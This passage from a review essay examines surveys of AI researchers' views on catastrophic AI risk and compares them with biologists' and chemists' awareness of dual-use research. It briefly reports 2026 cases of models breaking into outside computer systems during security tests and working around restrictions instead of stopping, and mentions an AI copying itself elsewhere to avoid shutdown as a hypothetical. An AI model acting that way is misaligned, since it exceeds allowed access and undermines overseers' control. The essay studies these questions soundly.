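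The figures are consistent if two numbers in the same column were swapped. In that case, 41% of the people who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, and 71% gave an extremely good outcome more than a 10% chance. The gap in pessimism would then be 41% against 34%. This agrees with the answers about extinction, where the median was 9% among people who had thought more and 5% among people who had thought little. People who have thought more therefore give higher estimates, but not dramatically higher ones.

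Even this modest link does not show that learning about the risk makes people worry, because people who already find AI alarming have more reason to read about it. AI Impacts gives the same warning about its own result. In the 2022 interviews, computer vision researchers were the least likely to have heard of AI safety and among the most likely to reject both arguments. They might have been convinced if they had read more, but their subfield could also explain their response. Researchers in reinforcement learning, who train systems to pursue rewards, were more receptive, perhaps because an AI with goals is easier to imagine for people who build something like it. Career stage could matter too, as *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* found that researchers with five years' experience or less tended to be more sympathetic to alignment research.

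The interviews also provide direct evidence that people can accept the alignment argument without any background in it. Of the 55 interviewees who called the argument valid, 30 had never heard of AI alignment. A little over half of those who had never heard of AI alignment called the argument valid, compared with a little over 60% of those who had.

Unfamiliarity with the arguments therefore explains researchers' lack of reasons for their views better than it explains their lack of concern. Many are already vaguely concerned. In Field's survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, including many who barely knew basic AI safety terms. If everyone who had thought little about the subject answered like those who had thought a lot, the average estimate would probably rise by a few percentage points, a smaller change than the increase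 in how many people could explain their estimates.

### Five minutes of reading

To separate cause from effect, Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short texts. They rated nine statements about AI before and after reading. The first text was Stuart Russell's summary of the alignment problem. The second was an older warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy about dangerous technologies in general, and the third was a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth, for comparison, was a news article on preventing malicious use of AI that didn't mention extinction.

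Answers moved slightly towards concern after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance, and which text people read made little difference. This is weaker evidence than Field suggests that researchers' worldviews are hard to shift. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text. With groups this small, a text would have had to move its readers by nearly a full point on the five-point scale to stand out reliably from the comparison article, and five minutes of reading rarely changes anyone's views that much. The people most likely to notice a change had also just written down their opinions and may have wanted to look consistent.

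So the test rules out a very large effect of a very small dose. It leaves open whether researchers are stubborn.

### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on people who had more exposure to the arguments. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then put counterarguments to him for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, attendees chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded.

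Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average rose from about 51% to 57%. Twenty-nine people moved up, six moved down and 54 stayed the same. The effect depended on how much people already knew. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine moved up and none moved down. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none moved up and two moved down.

This fits the idea that arguments have the most effect on people who are new to them. But the audience had chosen to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its average estimate beforehand was three times that of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed. Only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers in any subject. There was no comparison group, and the second survey came straight after the talk, when people may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. Around 40 people answered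 only the first survey, and they would include anyone who left early because they were unimpressed.

Before the talk, how much attendees had heard about the arguments did not predict how high they rated the risk, which counts against the explanation from unfamiliarity. This evidence would be stronger if the sample were random. People who know little about the arguments and aren't worried tend not to spend an evening at a talk like this, so the newcomers who came were probably more worried than most people new to the arguments.

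### Would a longer conversation work better?

An hour's conversation is likely to do more than a short text, because the reader of a text can't raise an objection and get an answer. One of Field's respondents complained that the reading extrapolated naively from a graph, and that by the same logic transistors would eventually shrink below the smallest possible length. This is a reasonable objection, and a conversation with that respondent would have to start by addressing it. Gates could respond to researchers' objections directly. When researchers said that people could physically stop a dangerous AI, Gates replied that an AI able to reason as well as a human might foresee this and copy itself elsewhere first. The researchers then had to find a better reason or give up the objection, and either would leave them with a more considered view.

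Skimming is also harder in a conversation. Someone who agrees with a statement on a form can forget it at once, but will probably remember defending it to a stranger for ten minutes.

Still, the two studies' results may differ mostly because they measured change differently. The 2022 follow-up asked people whether an interview had affected them, and it was easy to say yes to a pleasant interviewer. Field compared ratings before and after. If the researchers interviewed for the 2022 study had given ratings too, the average might barely have moved, with some people becoming more worried and others less.

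A randomised trial could settle whether the arguments change researchers' minds. It would need to recruit working researchers without mentioning the topic and record their estimates and reasons a few weeks beforehand, so that they were less likely to repeat an answer from memory when asked again. One group would then spend an hour discussing catastrophic risk with an interviewer. A second would spend an hour discussing another question about AI, since attention from a friendly stranger may have its own effect. A third would read the same arguments about catastrophic risk. Some of the interviewers should be sceptics, because otherwise it would be unclear whether researchers changed their estimates because they had thought harder or because they had been won over.

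Six months later, someone other than the interviewer should ask the questions again in different words, and assessors who don't know which group each researcher was in should judge the reasons given. A trial that counted only higher estimates as success would miss a researcher who went from a casual 5% to a well-argued 1%. The trial should also check what researchers did, such as starting a project or raising the subject in a lab meeting, and not just ask whether they felt affected.

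The trial would have to be bigger than any of these studies, but it would still be possible. Suppose 15% of researchers take some new action after discussing the risk, as in 2022, and 5% would have done so after discussing something else. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 140 people in each group, or 280 conversations, and Gates held 97 in about a month.

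## Could withholding judgement be the reasonable response?

A researcher who knows all the arguments about catastrophic AI risk may still have good reasons to decline to give an opinion. People who build a technology often see its uncertainties better than anyone. Forecasting is a different skill from engineering, other people specialise in the risk, and it is hard to check an argument about systems that don't exist yet. If most researchers without a firm view think like this, we don't need a psychological explanation for why they lack one.

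### Missile engineers and the certainty trough

In *Inventing Accuracy*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1990) found that trust in American nuclear missiles did not simply increase with a person's involvement in making them. He drew on 140 interviews with guidance engineers, military officers and senior officials such as the former defence secretary Robert McNamara.

The engineers had reason to doubt the official accuracy figures. The United States tested its long-range missiles over the Pacific, but in a war they would have flown over the Arctic. Missiles also tended to land in a cluster centred some way from the target. Because of this error, known as bias, no one could be certain of achieving the predicted accuracy, according to The New York Review of Books.

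Officers and officials who relied on the missiles but had not built them tended to accept the figures, while supporters of rival weapons, such as bombers, doubted them most. *The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) describes the same pattern for technology more generally. Uncertainty is high among the makers, falls to a trough among committed users, who are further from the work, and rises again among people further away still, who distrust the project or favour another one.

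*The core of the matter* reports a similar pattern among scientists who use samples from ocean drilling. Those who had served on the drilling programme's committees were warier because they knew how competition for resources could lead to contaminated samples. But the anthropologist Myanna Lahsen, who observed and interviewed climate modellers, found the trough too simple. It was hard to tell a model's makers from its users, and the modellers were sometimes worse than users at spotting flaws in their own models.

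O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that the researchers closest to AI are more uncertain about it, but their survey did not measure how certain anyone was. On a question about training data, 5% of the researchers answered "don't know", compared with 25% of the British public in another survey. This doesn't refute the certainty trough, which predicts doubt among outsiders too. A better test would compare the certainty of people who train the largest models with that of people who sell them.

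It is also unclear who counts as close to AI. Many machine learning researchers adapt or test models that a handful of companies trained, so they are more like MacKenzie's officers than his engineers. Even people who train the largest models have no experience with the more capable future systems that cause most of the worry.

If the pattern does hold, it would explain why researchers distrust confident claims, including claims that AI will be safe. An engineer's doubts can also amount to a firm view. *Technological Controversy and US Ballistic Missile Defence* (Spinardi, 2009) describes Safeguard, an American system for shooting down nuclear missiles. By April 1970 the president knew that Bell Labs, the main contractor, believed Safeguard could not do its job. The House of Representatives voted to shut it down in October 1975, just after it became operational.

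Other scientists also hold views despite their doubts. The climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Behind the climate hype* that the more people know about models, the less they trust them, yet she still uses them as a guide. Some of the disease modellers quoted in *Wrong, but Useful* had doubts about their models but still had advice they thought was good, and they worried that governments would ignore it if they were open about their uncertainty.

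### Engineers are not forecasters

Skill at building AI systems does not make someone good at predicting how fast those systems will improve or how they will affect society. For example, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute's panel predicted the length of the software tasks that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The panel made these predictions between 20 April and 11 May of that year, and length was measured by the time a human expert would need.

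The record stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted it would reach 3.4 hours by December. On 8 May the testing organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, so more than four-fifths of the predicted progress had occurred before the survey closed. The superforecasters did no better, with a median prediction of 3.5 hours.

Longer-term forecasts are even vaguer. The panel's median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panellists will agree that AI can outperform most professionals at nearly all non-physical work. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Given the 26-year gap between the last two dates, a researcher could reasonably decide not to settle on a date.

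But being unsure how large a risk is differs from knowing that it is small. Suppose a precaution costs C and would reduce the probability of a loss L by a fraction e. The precaution is worth taking if the probability of the loss is above C/(eL), so a very large loss can justify a low-cost precaution even when the loss is unlikely.

For example, suppose a precaution is worth taking only if the risk is above 1%. A researcher who is sure the risk is above or below 1% already knows whether to take the precaution. One who thinks the risk could be anywhere from 0.1% to 20% has the most to gain from looking into the question, provided that doing so could narrow the range.

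This argument has a limit, because almost any imaginable disaster has an unknown probability and nobody can investigate them all. A researcher needs some reason to investigate this one, and she has at least two. Many of her colleagues put the risk at several per cent, and it concerns the technology she works on.

Climate scientists have long had to work with this kind of uncertainty. Yearley (2009), in *Sociology and Climate Change after Kyoto*, points out that governments have to make decisions before anyone can test a climate model against the future. For two decades, scientists' estimate of how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide in the air doubled stayed close to 1.5°C to 4.5°C. Many suspended judgement on the exact number but firmly believed that warming mattered. AI researchers have less to base a judgement on, because climate models use known physics and modellers can compare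 them with past climates.

Asking for certainty can also be a way to avoid a decision. *Scientific Certainty Argumentation Methods (SCAMs)* argues that in environmental disputes the demand for proof is sometimes a political tactic, and that it works because most scientific findings are only probable. An AI researcher who asks for proof may have no such motive, but she could put off a decision for just as long.

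### Leaving it to the specialists

No scientist checks everything she relies on. A researcher who works on image recognition trusts other people to design her chips, and she can reasonably trust safety researchers to study catastrophic risk. If everyone in the field estimated the risk themselves, much of that effort would be wasted.

Specialists' estimates of catastrophic AI risk run from about zero to 99%, and Spinardi's history of missile defence shows how long such disagreements can last. Even specialists who supported missile defence disagreed about whether to put interceptors on the ground or in space, and doubts about whether either would work persisted for more than half a century. Nobody had ever used such a system against a nuclear attack, and test flights cost around $100 million each and could never be fully realistic. Nobody can stage a realistic AI catastrophe either, so a researcher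 who withholds judgement until the specialists agree may do so for her whole career.

She could average their estimates, but the average of zero and 99% is far from zero. She could also follow the group with the better arguments or the better record, but she would need to know something about both groups to choose. Relying on safety researchers alone is a problem because people who already worry about AI are more likely to go into safety. The same problem applies to people who make a career of scepticism.

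A more promising option is to adopt whatever the two sides agree on. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor (2025) and forecasters who expect AI to transform the world within years agreed that alignment remains unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems on its own, and that independent auditors should examine developers' work. A researcher who defers to both sides would have a view on what to do, even if she had none on how likely a catastrophe is.

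Somebody also has to form the judgement that others defer to. Some of the researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues thought computer scientists were best placed to understand AI's risks, and a computer scientist who believes that can't pass the question to another profession. Two-thirds of the respondents agreed that people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' real-world impacts, which is hard to reconcile with leaving those impacts entirely to others.

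Someone who is really deferring to others should be able to name the people she trusts and say roughly what they think. If she can't, she is only assuming that someone else is dealing with the problem.

### Arguments without examples

Many researchers distrust long arguments about systems that nobody has built, and some of those interviewed in 2022 asked for examples from current systems. This was a fair request, because machine learning is an experimental field in which theory often fails to predict what a new system will do. A long argument can also be unlikely to hold even when each step is likely. If it has six steps and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all six hold is about 26%.

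Some critics go further and distrust the arguments because of their origins. In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi trace current debates about AI to 1990s science fiction and call it a scandal that those ideas still shape discussion. An idea's origin is weak evidence about whether it is true, but it is a fair reason to want examples.

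There are now many more examples than in 2022, when most came from small experiments, such as the one with the agent that kept going to where the coin used to be. In 2026, several leading developers published reports of unintended behaviour by their own models. In some cases the models broke into other organisations' computer systems during security tests, and in others they worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

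None of these reports describes a catastrophe or establishes that a model would resist attempts to shut it down. A sceptic can also fairly blame part of the behaviour on badly designed tests, since in some of them the models were told they were in a simulation. But the reports do bear on one step of the argument for worry, the claim that a capable system given an ordinary task might push past the limits people set for it. That claim used to depend mostly on reasoning and toy examples, and now there are cases involving real systems and outside organisations.

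This evidence has not persuaded everyone. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) names a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as one trigger for a wave of alarm that September. Sinha argues that the panic about rogue artificial minds and the utopian hype about AI both come from misleading metaphors. Metaphors may mislead people in this way, but they don't change what a model did to someone's computers.

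A researcher who asked for real examples in 2022 can still say in 2026 that the examples so far are not enough, because a model breaking rules in a test is a long way from human extinction. But she should then be able to say what kind of example would be enough, and it should be one that could occur before a catastrophe.

### AI as a normal technology

Someone can follow all this evidence closely and still expect AI to change the world slowly. The best-known argument for this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They say that organisations adopt AI far more slowly than developers improve it, especially where mistakes are dangerous. One example is a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had seemed accurate, but in hospitals it missed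 two-thirds of cases.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, say that by "normal" they do not mean mundane or predictable. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, go further and call advanced AI transformative. They expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. For example, if AI speeds up drug discovery, clinical trials will still take years unless people find a way to speed them up too.

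Kapoor and colleagues also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, which many forecasts of explosive progress depend on. Most tests of this ability use tasks where it is easy to check whether the AI succeeded. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between these tasks and open-ended ones, so they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research. Expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. The team plans to repeat the tests regularly with newer models, to get early warning if the results change.

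This position is a serious alternative to alarm, and it doesn't dismiss the risks. Kapoor and colleagues regard alignment as one defence among many and want to give a central place to resilience, which is society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They expect highly capable models to stay widely available, so they don't think safety can depend on keeping those models from people who would misuse them.

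Slow adoption is less reassuring about misuse, however, because a criminal group doesn't need the kind of approval that may take a hospital ten years to give a new system. Resilience is a sensible answer, but somebody has to build it before it is needed. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a response to the 2025 essay, treats biosecurity as the most concrete catastrophic risk. It also argues that some of the essay's predictions about AI's skill at forecasting and persuasion have already failed or soon will.

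Whoever is right, a researcher who accepts the "normal technology" position for these reasons has a firm view of how AI will affect society, even if she gives no probability of catastrophe. She is not withholding judgement, so a colleague who has never considered the question cannot use her position to defend having no view.

### Telling suspended judgement from neglect

A researcher who says "nobody knows" may have thought about the question for years or not at all. One way to tell is to ask what would change her mind, and then see whether she changes it when that happens. For example, she might say in 2023 that she would worry more if a leading model broke into a real computer system without anyone intending it, and less if much more capable models went years without doing so. When such break-ins were reported in 2026, she would have had a reason to revise her opinion, while a colleague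 who had neglected the question would not have had an opinion to revise.

The conditions need to be recorded in advance, because it is easy to decide afterwards that the evidence was never the right kind. They also have to be possible to meet in time, so a condition that only a catastrophe could meet is useless. People who are already worried should likewise be able to say what would reassure them.

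Passing the test does not require a large change of mind. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters to forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, then asked them again about nine months later. In the second round, 74% stayed within one point of their first forecast, 15% went up by more than a point, and 11% went down by more than a point. Some of those who hardly moved may have ignored the news, but others may have expected it. The panel's written explanations could help to tell these two groups apart.

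Simply waiting for evidence also has a problem, because a consistent person can't expect her own estimate to rise. Suppose a researcher puts the risk at 5% today but thinks next year's news is equally likely to raise her estimate to 15% or lower it to 3%. Those figures average 9%, so her estimate should already be 9%. If she is fairly sure she will be more worried in a year, she has reason to be more worried now.

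Nobody appears to have given this test to a large sample of machine learning researchers. Probably only a minority of those without a firm view have reasoned their way to suspending judgement, since most respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey did not claim to have their own views on smarter-than-human machines. An easy way to start would be to ask researchers whether they had read any of the incident reports, whether anything in them was surprising, and what they would have predicted two years earlier.

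## How aware are biologists and chemists that their work could be misused?

The possibility of turning biology or chemistry into a weapon is much older than worry about AI. If biologists and chemists routinely think about it, the lack of firm views among machine learning researchers would need an explanation specific to AI. If they rarely do, that lack may reflect how most scientists treat remote risks from their own work. The evidence suggests that they rarely do, but nearly all of it concerns biologists, and it comes from small or self-selected groups.

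### Why biology

The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, a treaty that bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, came into force in March 1975. According to Smith, Martin and Novossiolova (2016), in *Microorganisms*, the situation changed completely in 2001, when the September attacks and a series of anthrax letters drew attention to how people could exploit modern biotechnology. The term "biosecurity" came into use around then to mean preventing the deliberate misuse of biological agents, as distinct from "biosafety", which means preventing accidents with them.

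Several experiments added to the concern. In 2001 Australian scientists reported that they had unexpectedly made the mousepox virus more dangerous. Another team built poliovirus artificially, and in 2012 two groups published work on bird flu viruses engineered to spread through the air. Each time, people argued about whether the experiment should have been done or published. Social scientists wanted to know whether ordinary biologists had noticed these debates.

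### Twenty-five seminars

Malcolm Dando, of a peace studies department, and the sociologist Brian Rappert held 25 seminars with academic biologists between October 2004 and May 2005, all but one in Britain. In *Codes of Conduct for the Life Sciences* (2005), they explain that their earlier interviews had suggested few biologists knew much about how their work could be misused. They feared that a questionnaire would ask people questions they did not understand, the problem Converse found with voters. So they presented cases such as the mousepox experiment, usually to fewer than forty people at a time, and let the audience argue.

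Specialists in biological weapons knew the mousepox experiment well, but Dando and Rappert were so surprised by their audiences' first responses that they began asking directly who had heard of it. They concluded that it would be "extremely unusual" to find more than 10% of an audience who had. Participants almost never mentioned the weapons treaty, and those who did rarely understood it.

The 10% is a rough upper limit, and a person can know that biology can be misused without having heard of one Australian study. The way participants reasoned is better evidence of their awareness. Nobody at any seminar explained step by step how research might help someone make a weapon, even to refute the idea.

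But they had many objections to controls. The main objection to reviewing experiments in advance was that stopping one was futile because somebody would do it elsewhere sooner or later. Many also said that results would get out whatever journals did, and that nobody could judge objectively which research was dangerous. Yet some said that publication did little harm because it is hard to repeat an experiment from an article. This can be consistent with results always getting out if knowledge spreads easily among experts and hardly at all beyond them, but participants don't seem to have worked that out beforehand.

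The AI researchers interviewed in 2022 similarly gave fluent objections to arguments that many of them had just heard for the first time. Dando and Rappert found that discussion tended to stop when they challenged the claim of inevitability directly, by pointing out how much more money was going to biodefence than to many tropical diseases. It went better when they waited until somebody raised a related matter, such as funding, and then asked whether science was really inevitable.

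### A larger survey, with a low response

The National Research Council's *A Survey of Attitudes and Actions on Dual Use Research* (2009) reports a larger survey. The council, working with the American Association for the Advancement of Science, emailed 10,000 of the association's life scientists between August and October 2007. Only 1,570, about 16%, completed the questionnaire, and the committee in charge warned readers not to generalise from them to American life scientists as a whole.

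People close to the subject may have been more likely to reply. A quarter of respondents said they had worked with "select agents", the dangerous organisms and toxins that the US government regulates. The National Academies' *Results of the Survey* estimates that fewer than 10% of the country's working life scientists could legally have been doing so at the time. Part of the gap may come from respondents who had done such work before the rules existed or who misunderstood the term.

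Even in this group, only 16% of those doing research thought their own work had dual-use potential. The questionnaire also described seven categories of experiment that a federal advisory board had identified as possibly needing special review. Eighty-two people said their current research fell into at least one category, but 30% of them (only about 25 people) said their research was not dual-use. The board did not assume that everything in its categories was dangerous. But the questionnaire defined dual-use research broadly, as research that "could be misapplied", and it is hard to see how an experiment on the board's list could fall outside that definition.

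Of the 1,744 people who answered the question, 260 (15%) had changed how they worked because they feared misuse. About 9% had limited their conversations about their research, 4% had decided against an experiment, and 4% against working with particular people. Only 1% had held back a manuscript. Some of these decisions may have been bad, since the committee was disturbed to find a few respondents expressing negative views of foreign scientists.

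Most committee members had not expected so many people to have acted, and neither had other specialists. In March 2008, 59 people at a biosecurity forum in Budapest guessed how many American life scientists had taken such steps, and 43 guessed fewer than ten. Their mistake is understandable, because nobody sees an experiment that a scientist decided not to do. People who say that AI researchers ignore catastrophic risk could be making the same mistake.

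The survey also asked for probabilities, and the answers were much like those AI researchers give, with many round numbers. On average, respondents saw a 28% chance that dual-use research would contribute to an act of bioterrorism within five years. The median was 10%, and the most common answers were 5%, 10% and 50%. On the questions about an attack anywhere in the world and an attack in the United States, the most common answer was 50%, which many people give when they have no idea. Twenty-nine respondents thought an attack in the United States was more likely than an attack anywhere in the world, which is impossible.

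### Knowing the debate and exempting one's own laboratory

By 2012 some biologists were much better informed. *Life scientists’ views and perspectives on the regulation of dual-use research* (Engel-Glatter and Ienca, 2018) reports interviews with 19 scientists in Switzerland between October 2012 and February 2013, all of whom knew about the debate over dual-use research. This is weak evidence that awareness had risen among biologists in general, because the interviewees worked in microbiology, virology or cell biology, the bird flu dispute was in the news, and their invitations mentioned biosecurity.

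Almost none of the interviewees had considered biosecurity in their own work. They said that their microbes caused only mild disease or did not infect humans, or that they were studying how microbes interact with their hosts, not engineering them. These were reasonable answers, since none of their projects met the American advisory board's definition of research of concern. But one interviewee realised during the conversation that the work had dual-use potential, and others might have done so if someone had asked them earlier. Engel-Glatter and Ienca suspect that the narrow official definition discourages scientists from looking further.

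All 19 participants had thought about accidents, for which Switzerland has strict rules, but none reported any training on dual-use issues. Some confused biosafety with biosecurity, perhaps because German has a single word for both.

The bird flu dispute also led the Swiss Academy of Sciences to hold discussions with 46 scientists, most of them senior academics. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* (Oeschger and Jenal, 2018) reports that awareness was highest among people who worked with harmful infectious agents and some of those in synthetic biology, which tries to make living things easier to engineer. These researchers said they already considered biosecurity when designing experiments and often discussed it with colleagues. Participants thought awareness was low everywhere else, including among biosafety officers and institute managers.

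That last finding is partly a guess about people who did not attend, and the Budapest poll shows how wrong such guesses can be. Pluralistic ignorance could produce the same impression. Two of the reports were more direct. Graduate students said that misuse had not come up at university, even in courses on biosafety or scientific integrity, and participants from more than 30 institutes knew of only one with specific guidelines for responsible behaviour.

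The Swiss participants mostly considered misuse very unlikely compared with other criminal or terrorist threats, but most still wanted to discuss it, so biologists can be aware of the risk without being worried about it. Vinke, Rais and Millett (2022) point out in *The Dual-Use Education Gap* that the risks have spread beyond pathogen research. Low awareness in those other fields would therefore still matter.

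### What biologists expect of each other

Most of these studies compare biologists with what security specialists would like them to know. In *Unmet Expectations*, Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025) instead compared them with their own standards. They asked researchers how often they considered a risk in their own laboratory, and how often a typical scientist in their research community should consider it. Both questions used the same scale, from "never or almost never" to "daily". Researchers met their own standard if they considered the risk at least as often as they thought a typical scientist should.

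The survey took place in January and February 2022 at one leading American university, among people who directly manipulate DNA or RNA. Of the 347 people invited, 183 (53%) responded, but Greene and colleagues removed 56 who had rushed through the questions or failed an attention check. That left 127, including 27 faculty members. The rest were mostly postdoctoral researchers and graduate students.

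To keep the survey short, each participant got questions about only one subject, chosen at random. Thirty-five people got questions about laboratory accidents, 37 about deliberate misuse of a laboratory's materials, and 33 about releasing information that others could use to cause harm. The other 22 answered separate questions. Some people skipped questions, so each result is based on few answers.

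| Risk | Faculty who met their own standard | Others who met it | Had formal training on it | Felt unofficially responsible for considering it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory accident | 3 of 6 | 4 of 19 | 70% | 71% |
| Deliberate misuse | 1 of 7 | 1 of 24 | 13% | 82% |
| Release of dangerous information | 4 of 6 | 4 of 22 | 7% | 93% |

Nearly everyone thought that a typical scientist should consider each of these risks at least once a year, but most people considered them less often than they thought a scientist should. When asked about misuse risks and information risks, respondents who were not faculty most often said they never, or almost never, considered them in their own laboratory.

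Groups of six or seven faculty members are too small to compare one risk with another. With all three risks combined, however, 8 of 19 faculty members met their own standard, compared with 9 of 65 other people, a gap that would rarely arise by chance. Faculty also agreed strongly that considering such risks was part of their official job, while the others were divided. This suggests that the people who do most of the laboratory work are the least likely to think about how it could cause harm.

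In Greene and colleagues' counts, participants met their standards about equally often for accidents (7 of 25) and information (8 of 28), and less often for misuse (2 of 31). Greene and colleagues say that participants did so more often for accidents than for either of the other risks, but the counts support this only for misuse.

The differences in training are much larger. Roughly four people (13%) had training on misuse and two (7%) on information, while most of those asked about accidents had received some instruction. Training evidently does not guarantee that people think about a risk, since most of those asked about accidents still fell short. Controlled trials would be needed to show whether it helps at all. For all three risks, the most common answer was that they never or almost never came up at laboratory meetings.

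Yet large majorities felt at least a slight unofficial responsibility to consider the risks. Only seven participants said that career pressures encourage life scientists to consider any of these risks. Most said that the pressures discourage it, though only mildly on average. They expected dealing with dangerous information to be a light burden when designing a study and a heavier one when writing it up, by which time a researcher has more to lose.

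Some scientists may think about risk less often than they expect of their colleagues because their own work is safer. Of the 91 people who estimated how much harm their laboratory could do if they were careless, 71 said none or a small amount. This can explain only part of the gap between standards and behaviour, because most scientists in a field can't be safer than the typical one, unless this university happened to do unusually safe work. People may also have named a high standard because it sounded responsible. If so, they probably overstated how often they consider risk for the same reason, and the real figures would be even lower.

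The survey covered only one university, and the half who did not respond may have been less interested in the subject. It is still the best evidence on the gap between accepting a duty and acting on it. Machine learning may have a similar gap. Most of Field's respondents thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but most of AI Impacts' respondents did not claim to have their own views on smarter-than-human machines.

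### Chemists

Comparable surveys of chemists are hard to find, but organisations have long said that chemists need to know more about their field's own treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 2002 the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC), the field's worldwide scientific body, called for greater efforts to make scientists aware of the treaty, according to its *Education, outreach, and codes of conduct to further the norms and obligations*. Twenty years later the OPCW (2022), which oversees the treaty, was running a training to raise awareness among students and young researchers. A report on education for the OPCW treats such work as part of preventing the return of chemical weapons, and no longer only as a way of telling people the rules.

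This record suggests that for two decades officials have thought awareness was too low. It doesn't show how low awareness is, and organisations that run educational programmes have some incentive to think people need them.

Fabio Urbina and colleagues, who used machine learning to look for new drugs, wrote in a 2022 commentary that they had never thought about misuse until a conference invited them to speak about it. They had spent years on work meant to improve health, and nothing in that work had prompted the question. They are a single team, but other scientists may have had the same experience without admitting it.

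### Is low awareness the right diagnosis?

Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014) think that efforts to make scientists aware of misuse mostly address the wrong problem. They spent years attending meetings on biosecurity and synthetic biology. Their paper, *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, takes the term "uncomfortable knowledge" from the social scientist Steve Rayner, who uses it for facts that an institution ignores because they would upset the simplified picture it relies on.

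Marris and colleagues argue that research published by a well-meaning scientist rarely gives a terrorist much help in building a weapon. They say that much of what makes an experiment work is tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people learn by practice and can't get from an article. They add that a weapons programme needs different teams for research, production and testing. Their example is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to develop biological weapons and failed.

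If they are right, a biologist unworried about misuse may understand the practical difficulties better than the people who want to educate her. Several of the Swiss interviewees gave these same reasons, saying that an attacker would need expensive facilities and years of laboratory experience.

The picture also puts the danger outside the laboratory, although the US government concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at its own Department of Defense, sent the 2001 anthrax letters. Marris and colleagues complain that people at policy meetings spend hours on amateur biologists and hardly discuss military money, even though one American defence agency planned to spend $115 million on a single synthetic biology programme between 2014 and 2018. They add that awareness campaigns treat scientists as "naive dupes", which may put them off. In an earlier study, Caitriona McLeish and Paul Nightingale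 found that British scientists were far more willing to help when others saw them as guardians.

Some evidence suggests that most biologists do work with little potential for misuse. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (2014) notes that the United States added billions of dollars to biodefence research funding after 2001, but that people kept citing the same few worrying experiments. This could mean that dangerous research is rare, or that reviewers had no good way to recognise it because the official schemes did not specify how to weigh possible future harms against benefits.

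Marris and colleagues are right that being unconcerned is different from being unaware. Their criticism is mainly about emphasis, since they accept that education is worthwhile as part of a larger strategy. But many biologists do seem to be unaware. Someone who had thought about tacit knowledge and rejected the danger should be able to describe it, and nobody at the British seminars did. The scientists surveyed by Greene and colleagues also fell short of standards they had set themselves, so the result is hard to blame on a security expert's exaggerated fears.

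The argument from tacit knowledge may also be getting weaker, given the AI companies' concern in 2025 that chatbots could help novices make biological weapons. A chatbot can't give a novice years of practice, but unlike an article, it can answer questions when an experiment goes wrong.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The comparison works best for the misuse of AI. A researcher who develops a better language model is in much the same position as a biologist who publishes a method. The work has good uses, a stranger would have to do the harm, and it is hard to tell in advance which result will matter. An AI researcher can also make the same excuses as biologists, that somebody else would have done the work anyway or that her own project is too ordinary to be dangerous. The studies of biologists suggest that many people will say this without having checked whether it is true.

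The comparison with dual-use research works less well when the AI system itself goes wrong. *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research* describes two kinds of actor in a dual-use case: the original researchers and the people who put their work to another use. An AI system that escapes human control could cause a catastrophe without the second kind of actor, so the argument that terrorists have easier methods would not apply. One Swiss interviewee said that the inventors of the car are not responsible for deaths in car accidents. That is a fair defence for accidents caused by reckless driving, but not for those caused by faulty brakes.

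Laboratory accidents are a closer match than misuse for this kind of AI risk, and biologists are far more likely to have had training on them. But biologists can learn from past accidents, and a virus does not plan its escape from a lab. Some arguments for worrying about AI suggest that a capable system might do something similar, so experience with ordinary failures could be a poor guide.

Experts also agree much more about the hazard in biology than in machine learning. They accept that an infectious disease can kill millions of people, and governments keep lists of the organisms they consider most dangerous, so a virologist can check whether she works with one. Machine learning has no such list, and its researchers still dispute whether the worst outcomes are possible. A biologist who says she never thinks about misuse is probably neglecting a danger that she would recognise if someone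 mentioned it. An AI researcher who says the same may have considered loss of control years ago and decided that it won't happen.

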